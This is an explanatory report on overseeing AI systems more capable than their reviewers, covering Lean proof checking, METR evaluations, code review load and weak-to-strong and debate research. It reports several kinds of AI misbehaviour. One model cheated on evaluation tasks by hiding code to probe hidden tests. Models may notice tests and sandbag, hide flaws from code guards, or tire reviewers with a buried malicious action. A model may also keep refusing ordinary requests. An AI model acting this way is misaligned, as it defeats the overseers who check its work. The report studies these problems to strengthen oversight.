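Turan assumed this rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people. The simulation shows that more human review can make a system less safe, but a company can't use it to work out how many actions to send for review. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, which is too optimistic if the agent is more capable than the person.

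An attacker could tire the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, with a filter that sent 88% of harmless actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time when it came after 50 harmless ones. With a filter that sent only 26% of harmless actions for review, the attack didn't work until the malicious action came after about 100 harmless ones.

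## Field evidence: reviewing AI work that exceeds the reviewer

Outside experiments, people already review AI work that they couldn't have produced themselves. These cases show oversight under real conditions, but they are much weaker evidence of what makes it reliable. An experimenter knows the right answers and can change the reviewer while keeping the work the same. In a company, nobody knows how many flaws went unnoticed. The best reviewers may also get the riskiest work, which could have the most flaws left after review even if they caught more than other reviewers would have.

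### Proofs that a program checks

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had failed to settle for more than 20 years (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis the exponent could never fall below some fixed fraction of n. The refutation means that the exponent can be made smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

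Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof checked in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reports in its refutation paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

Lean is a language for writing proofs in so much detail that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from Lean's basic assumptions, unless the kernel has a bug. This holds regardless of how capable or honest the prover is, and even if no person could follow the argument. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof relies on, so a prover can't add one without detection.

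A proof checker also withstands repeated attempts to pass a wrong proof far better than a human referee does. If a referee accepts one wrong proof in 1,000, an AI that submits 1,000 different wrong proofs has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, while the proof checker Lean rejects all of them.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. Definitions can also be wrong in subtler ways. For example, a formal version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has to define a step of computation. If the definition counted arithmetic on numbers of any length as a single step, 3-SAT would be easy, as computer scientists have known since the 1970s. Lean would accept a correct proof of this result, but the result wouldn't apply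 to real computers. The simpler proofs that researchers posted help because people who can follow a proof can check whether it answers the question they meant to ask.

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

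The conjecture is, roughly, that if a polynomial of low degree always stays between 0 and 1 but varies noticeably, at least one of its variables must have a substantial influence on it. It matters because a separate argument uses it to conclude that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. A certificate for the conjecture doesn't cover that argument unless someone formalises the argument too.

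In both cases, people had failed to find a proof but could use Lean to check the AI's. It helped that researchers had stated both questions long before an AI answered them. When an AI chooses the question or writes the formal statement, people also have to check that work themselves, because Lean can't.

### Evaluating models that match skilled people

Evaluators oversee AI systems by estimating their capabilities. This requires tasks that the systems sometimes fail, and such tasks are running out. In early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described its recently expanded set of software tasks as nearly saturated. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't determine an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

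By November, METR had harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. This time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The doubling time of the time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. METR bases each task's length on the average time of successful human attempts, but for some tasks only a few people tried or nobody finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon would really be about 12 or 62 hours.

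Human working time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

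Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, although METR's staff still found none of the models' evaluations useful. Matt Putz, who contributed to the report, expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

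The scores on evaluation design depend on how well METR's researchers can judge it. If a model designed a test for a risk that none of them had thought of, they might underrate the test. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) also used a dataset of conceptual arguments with human ratings. A model that judged the arguments better than the raters did would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

A capable model can exploit the check even when a task is checkable. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected these attempts and whether it counted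 them as failures.

AI progress may also be fastest where checking is easiest. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can verify the answers and developers can use the results for training. This is somewhat reassuring, because a wide capability gap does less harm when a program can check the work. But it also means the best-documented successes come from subjects where work is unusually easy to check.

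### Who reviews AI-written code

Automated tests miss much of what a human reviewer looks for in code. In research listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes.

That shows how much human review adds to the tests, at least by the maintainers' own standards, but not how reliable the maintainers are. Some of their objections may have been mistaken, and some of the changes they accepted may be flawed. The AI agents might also have fixed many of the problems if they had received the maintainers' comments.

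The volume of code makes thorough human review harder. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. If the same people spent the same total time on review, each line would get an eighth of the attention. Anthropic's automated reviewer does part of this work, but a company test on past incidents suggests that it misses many serious bugs.

OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. A researcher who spent two hours of an eight-hour day reviewing the agents' work would have five minutes for each hour of it.

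In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that people still choose what to work on, pick which ideas and results deserve more effort, and have the final say on whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A person can make all these decisions without reading the code behind a result, so they may have no way of noticing a bug that makes a method look better than it is.

The agents still often make mistakes. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running trained models). Reviewers can therefore do more good by concentrating on these coding tasks than by dividing their attention equally.

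Field trials that isolate the effect of AI have also become hard to run. METR randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, to measure how much time AI saved. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed up their work. Others ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task took. A trial that randomly withheld AI review could have the same problems.

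### Testing as the bottleneck in science

Scientists may be making a similar shift from producing work to checking it. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

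Scientists may be testing as many hypotheses as before, with the backlog growing because they are thinking of more. Their answers are also their own impressions, which don't measure how often the checks reach the right conclusion. A laboratory test can still be reliable when an AI proposes a hypothesis that no scientist would have thought of. But experiments take time and there are too many hypotheses, so better reviewers alone wouldn't clear the backlog.

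### Oversight demand and oversight capacity

In their March 2026 paper on automating AI research, Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight demand (how much oversight a research process needs) from oversight capacity (how much an organisation can provide). Capacity includes expertise as well as resources such as staff time and monitoring tools. An organisation may achieve less oversight than its capacity allows because of cost or negligence.

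For example, a company's AI-written code might need 400 hours of expert review a week. The company has reviewers for 300 hours but uses them for only 200, because it wants to release a product sooner. Its oversight gap, the hours needed minus the hours done, is 200 hours, and it could halve that by fully using the reviewers it already has. But if the reviewers can't understand the code, extra hours won't help, and counting hours overstates the company's capacity for oversight.

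Automation can raise or lower both the demand for oversight and the capacity for it. More capable AI systems may make fewer errors, which lowers demand, but they also produce more work to review, and faster progress can raise the stakes of each decision. AI can increase capacity by taking over routine work, which gives researchers more time for review. It also leaves detailed logs that a human colleague wouldn't. But researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to find errors, and a company with fewer researchers has fewer potential reviewers. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers might spend the time they save on making AI more capable, which could increase the demand for oversight.

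A wider capability gap mainly reduces the reviewer's capacity to catch flaws, because the reviewer understands less of the work. The gap could grow without immediate harm if the AI's error rate fell fast enough to compensate. To find out whether that is happening, a company would have to measure the AI's error rate separately from its reviewers' ability to catch errors.

### What companies would have to record

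Chan and colleagues propose that companies track the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight it received. They expect this to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies, because someone has to tag each piece of work and follow it up. OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* report (2026) covers how researchers spend their time, which is close to another of Chan and colleagues' proposals, but time spent on review is a poor measure of how many flaws it catches.

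Even a complete record of defects could make careful review look worse than a quick glance if the riskier changes get the careful review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 risky changes contain a flaw, and careful review catches 60. Of 1,000 routine changes, 20 contain a flaw, and a quick glance catches two. The company later finds 40 flaws in the carefully reviewed code and 18 in the rest, although careful review caught 60% of the flaws and the quick glance only 10%. The company could avoid this problem by assigning some changes to careful review at random. It would also need to record each reviewer's objections and how many were mistaken.

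When flaws are planted, the total is known, so evaluators can calculate what share reviewers catch. But Chan and colleagues caution that such tests have to run in isolated environments, which may change how a model behaves. Research in METR's *Notes* found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake. A model that recognises a test may sabotage its work less skilfully during the test than in real use, which would make the oversight look better than it is.

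Confidentiality is a further obstacle for outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators internal evidence but redacted most of what they found most informative so that it wouldn't help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Review records could be just as sensitive if they describe unreleased systems.

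A company can estimate how many flaws it has missed by having two people review the same code separately. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. The first reviewer found two-thirds of the second one's flaws, so she probably finds about two-thirds of all flaws. That would put the total at 60. The two reviewers found 50 between them, so they would have missed ten.

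This estimate fails when the capability gap is wide. If the code contains another 40 flaws that neither reviewer could understand, their counts stay the same, but the first reviewer has found only 40% of the flaws. A company could look for such flaws by having later, more capable models recheck old code. But it would learn how reliable its reviewers had been with last year's AI only after they had moved on to reviewing a stronger one.

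## Why some oversight results improve as the supervised model grows stronger

A company that can't measure how well it oversees its newest model has to extrapolate from experiments, and their results are mixed. Some oversight results improve as the overseen system gets stronger. Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with the student's size on language benchmarks, and judges of story debates became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But PGR fell on chess puzzles, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, and more capable models got more hidden flaws past the guards that read their code. At least five mechanisms could explain the improvements, and some of them would disappear if the overseen system were trying to mislead its overseer.

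### Labels that point to something the student knows

A stronger student may do better with weak labels because it already knows more about the task. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. In its model, the student can already answer in several ways, and the labels only have to show which way the overseer wants.

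In one experiment, Falcon 7B, a small model, was told to answer questions like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne. GPT-3.5 was then shown some of Falcon's answers and asked the same question. It copied the pirate slang but named the right actor, Paul Newman.

A student model's knowledge is useful only if training doesn't overwrite it. Training GPT-3.5 on Falcon's answers worked less well than showing it those answers. After the training, GPT-3.5 responded to a request for words that rhyme with "instruct" with pirate talk and no rhymes, although it had found rhymes easily before. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical model, ordinary fine-tuning on consistently biased labels leaves an error that extra labels can't remove.

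This explanation fits chess less well, because the larger students had much higher ceilings but hardly benefited from them. But a ceiling measures what a student can learn from correct labels, which may be far more than it knows beforehand.

A student doesn't always need prior knowledge to beat its teacher, either. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can do so even when both are two-layer networks whose bottom layer is random and fixed. Some of the improvement may just come from removing noise. *What Makes a Strong Model* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can filter out random error left over from its teacher's training. According to *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), it can also compensate for a teacher that fitted the quirks of its data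 too closely. Both mechanisms work mainly on random errors, so they are less likely to correct an overseer's settled misconceptions.

### How much the student gains by disagreeing

A student can improve on its labels only by disagreeing with some of them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions it gains at least as much as it disagrees:

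$$\text{error}(\text{student, truth}) \le \text{error}(\text{teacher, truth}) - \text{error}(\text{student, teacher})$$

The student's error is at most its teacher's error minus the misfit, which is how far the student remains from the teacher's labels after training. All three are measured as the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

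The geometric proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point and the squared distance between two points as the error. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the teacher. If the reachable points form a flat surface that contains the truth but not the teacher, the line from teacher to student meets the surface at a right angle, so teacher, student and truth form a right triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is the sum of the other two squared distances, which here means 0.30 = 0.20 + 0.10.

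If the surface has edges, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle, which puts the student even closer to the truth. It can't be narrower, because a small step towards the truth would then also bring the student closer to the teacher, and the student is already at the nearest point.

If the student can reproduce all of the teacher's mistakes, training makes it match the teacher exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student's error is 0.30, the same as the teacher's. Greater ability therefore helps when it lets the student represent the truth, but hurts when it lets the student copy the teacher's mistakes.

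The theorem assumes that the student fits the labels as closely as it can and is capable of producing the correct predictions. The set of predictions it can produce must also be convex, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. This holds when researchers train only a model's last layer. A second version of the theorem allows for a limited number of labels and a student that can only come close to the correct predictions, but it adds error terms. Neither version covers yes-or-no verdicts, which are what most overseers give.

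In simulations, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. On a real task, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the formula (teacher's error minus misfit) underestimated the student's error. For the best of eight teachers, it gave 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. The student with the lowest predicted error was still the best of the eight. To choose a student this way, however, an overseer needs an answer key to measure each teacher's true error.

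Disagreement can also mean that the student is worse than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues made the larger network the teacher and the smaller one the student, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Something similar happened when the larger network was the student but they cut its pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. An overseer therefore can't tell from disagreement alone whether the student is correcting the overseer's mistakes or making new ones.

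### Mistakes with correct neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a different account for classification. Its teacher was a crude rule that called a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. The rule gave no label when the two words appeared equally often. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing else.

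The student model started from representations that place texts with similar meanings close together. A negative review that calls a film an "incredible waste of time" gets the wrong label, but it resembles many correctly labelled negative reviews. If the student treats similar reviews alike, it can't copy the mistake without getting many of those reviews wrong too.

Lang and colleagues call the condition for this "expansion". Roughly, if any large enough group makes up some share of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must make up at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. If c is 0.8, any half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours that make up at least 40% of the mislabelled reviews.

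The researchers used paraphrases as neighbours and estimated c separately for negative and positive reviews.

| | Estimated c | Rule wrong | Student wrong (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes where expansion was strong but, on balance, none where it was weak. A stronger model may have better representations, which would place more of the overseer's mistakes near correctly labelled examples. But if the overseer misjudges a whole class of similar examples, even good representations will group those mistakes together.

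### Too many weak labels

More labels from a weak teacher can make the student worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows when this happens in linear regression. In its first model, teacher and student are equally capable, and both train until they fit their data perfectly. With 400 coefficients to learn, a student given 400 or more of the teacher's labels becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer labels, it keeps only part of what the teacher learned, and it improves on the teacher if it loses more error than useful signal. In one simulation, the student beat its teacher only when it had more than about 38 but fewer than 400 labels.

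In the second model, the student can also have more features to learn from than its teacher. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, then determines how much of the teacher's error the student learns. In a simulation with 400 input dimensions, a teacher with 64 features labelled 900 examples. Students with about 120 to 400 features beat the teacher, but any student with more than 400 would copy it exactly, so making the student stronger helped only up to a point. When features are scarcer than labels, extra labels do no harm and can help.

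Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues as evidence that large language models behave similarly. Beyond some number of teacher-labelled examples, the students' advantage over their teachers shrank towards zero, even with a wide capability gap. Training for too long can have the same effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a small neural network that corrects its teacher's labels early in training and can then get worse if training continues. This matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw in reward modelling.

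### An opponent who can expose falsehoods

Most debate experiments involve no training on the judge's verdicts, so their results need another explanation. Truth may be easier to defend when an opponent can attack false claims. That would explain why persuasiveness helped the judge in the story debates but did harm in the consultancies, where the consultant had no opponent. Khan and colleagues suggest that chatbots already defend correct answers well because of how companies train them, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their defence of wrong ones.

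Having an opponent doesn't always make oversight improve as debaters grow stronger. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, more skilled debaters didn't clearly gain more from defending the truth when the judge could see everything they could. One possible reason, as in the prime-number debate, is that an opponent may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw.

### Information the judge can check

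A stronger helper may also find better evidence. When human judges got a debate about a story wrong, the most common cause was that the debater arguing for the correct answer had made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. A more capable debater would choose better ones, and the judge could trust them because software had checked them against the story. This would also explain why Kenton and colleagues saw clearer improvement from stronger debaters when an article was hidden from the judge.

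Critics helped in a similar way on code and logic puzzles, where a judge can test a claimed error. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, three model pairings benefited. Their judges' scores rose by 21 to 25 points for identifying incorrect solutions and by 4 to 7 points for identifying correct ones. However, these pairings also had the most capable models, so general ability may have contributed.

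Results also depend on why the questions are hard. Carro and colleagues note that their questions were hard because they required unfamiliar facts, not long chains of reasoning. This probably made it easier for their human judges to benefit from debate.

Stronger debaters made no clear difference in the debate game of Engels and colleagues, even on QuALITY stories, although better evidence should have helped those judges too. With only 20 questions per dataset, the researchers could have missed a modest improvement.

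### When ability stops helping the adversary

Oversight can remain reliable against stronger adversaries if their extra ability is of little use in the game. This may have happened in the role-played escape, where models of different ability used much the same strategies.

In the theory of Engels and colleagues, there are two possible reasons why more capable adversaries might win no more often than weaker ones. They may all be on the upper plateau, where more ability no longer helps, or all on the lower plateau, where they are still too weak for a little more ability to matter. In the second case, a future model could suddenly start winning more. The models Engels and colleagues tested cover too narrow a range to show which explanation is right.

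In the code game, working flaws from stronger models were no harder to spot on average. But ChatGPT-4o wrote one flaw that only three guards found. A model that could reliably write flaws like that would win far more often, so the average doesn't show that adversaries had reached a limit. In Mafia, adversaries showed no sign of reaching one.

### Measures that flatter

PGR is a ratio, so it can stay the same or even rise while a stronger student falls further short of its ceiling.

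An oversight method can look better with a weaker overseer because the overseer's baseline is lower. In their 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped the weakened judge more, which they attribute to that judge having more room to improve. This can't fully explain the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which collaboration beat debate with the weakest judges but lost to it with stronger ones. If the stronger judges merely had less room to improve, collaboration's advantage should have shrunk, not reversed.

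Some tests also strengthen both sides at once. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between copies of the same model, so a more persuasive liar always faced a more persuasive opponent. Suppose a debater has an Elo rating of 100 when defending the truth and 0 when defending a falsehood, which means the judge is right 64% of the time. Accuracy rises to 76% if training raises these ratings to 300 and 100, but falls to 50% if only the liar improves, to 100.

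Debate is designed to use two copies of the same model, so using them here isn't a flaw in the experiment. But the rising accuracy is weak evidence about what happens when a strong system faces a weaker, trusted opponent.

### Matching explanations to results

Few of the experiments varied one possible cause at a time, so most of the explanations in this table are inferences.

| What became stronger | Result | Likeliest explanation |
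|---|---|---|
| Student, language benchmarks (Burns and colleagues) | PGR rose | Larger students knew more about the task beforehand |
| Student, chess (Burns and colleagues) | PGR fell | Weak labels drew out little of what larger students could learn |
| Model criticising its own summaries (Saunders and colleagues) | It found more to criticise | Its skill as a critic grew faster than its summaries improved |
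| Both debaters, story hidden (Khan and colleagues) | Judge more accurate | Better quotations, and an opponent to challenge false claims |
| Consultant, story hidden (Khan and colleagues) | Judge less accurate | No opponent to challenge false claims |
| Both debaters, nothing hidden (Kenton and colleagues) | Little change | The judge depended less on what the debaters said |
| Both debaters, common misconceptions (Engels and colleagues) | No change | Both sides improved together |
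| Adversary, hidden code flaws (Engels and colleagues) | Guard won less often | More of the flaws worked |
| Adversary, role-played escape (Engels and colleagues) | Little change | The game may not have rewarded better plans |

### If the overseen system wants to mislead

The explanations for weak-to-strong training are the least likely to hold for a system that tries to mislead its overseer. The misfit theorem assumes that the student's only aim is to match its labels as closely as it can. A student with other aims could copy its overseer's mistakes to hide what it knows, or disagree only where doing so serves those aims.

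Expansion could also fail. Scattered mistakes usually have correctly labelled neighbours, but a system that chooses its own answers can look for a whole class that the overseer always misjudges. Nearly every neighbour of a mislabelled answer is then mislabelled too. The Llama model that refused ordinary requests found such a class without being told to deceive.

An opponent doesn't have to be honest to expose falsehoods, because debate rewards it for winning. But two copies of a deceptive model share a goal, so they might try to deceive the judge rather than beat each other. A company could use a different model that it trusts as the opponent, but that model would probably be weaker.

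Checkable information should remain the most reliable as the supervised model grows stronger, because a verified quotation is accurate whoever supplies it. But the model can still leave things out, as dishonest consultants did in the story experiments. Checking the evidence it gives doesn't solve this unless someone else can supply what is missing.

Limits on what an adversary can gain are dependable when the rules impose them. For example, a prover can't see the verifier's coin, and Lean rejects an invalid proof however capable its author is. The rules don't impose the flat line in the escape game, where researchers told the models to escape but never trained them to. Training one of those models against a single guard, while keeping its general ability about the same, would test whether the line depends on this lack of training. If the model then won more often, the line was flat because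 the models lacked practice.
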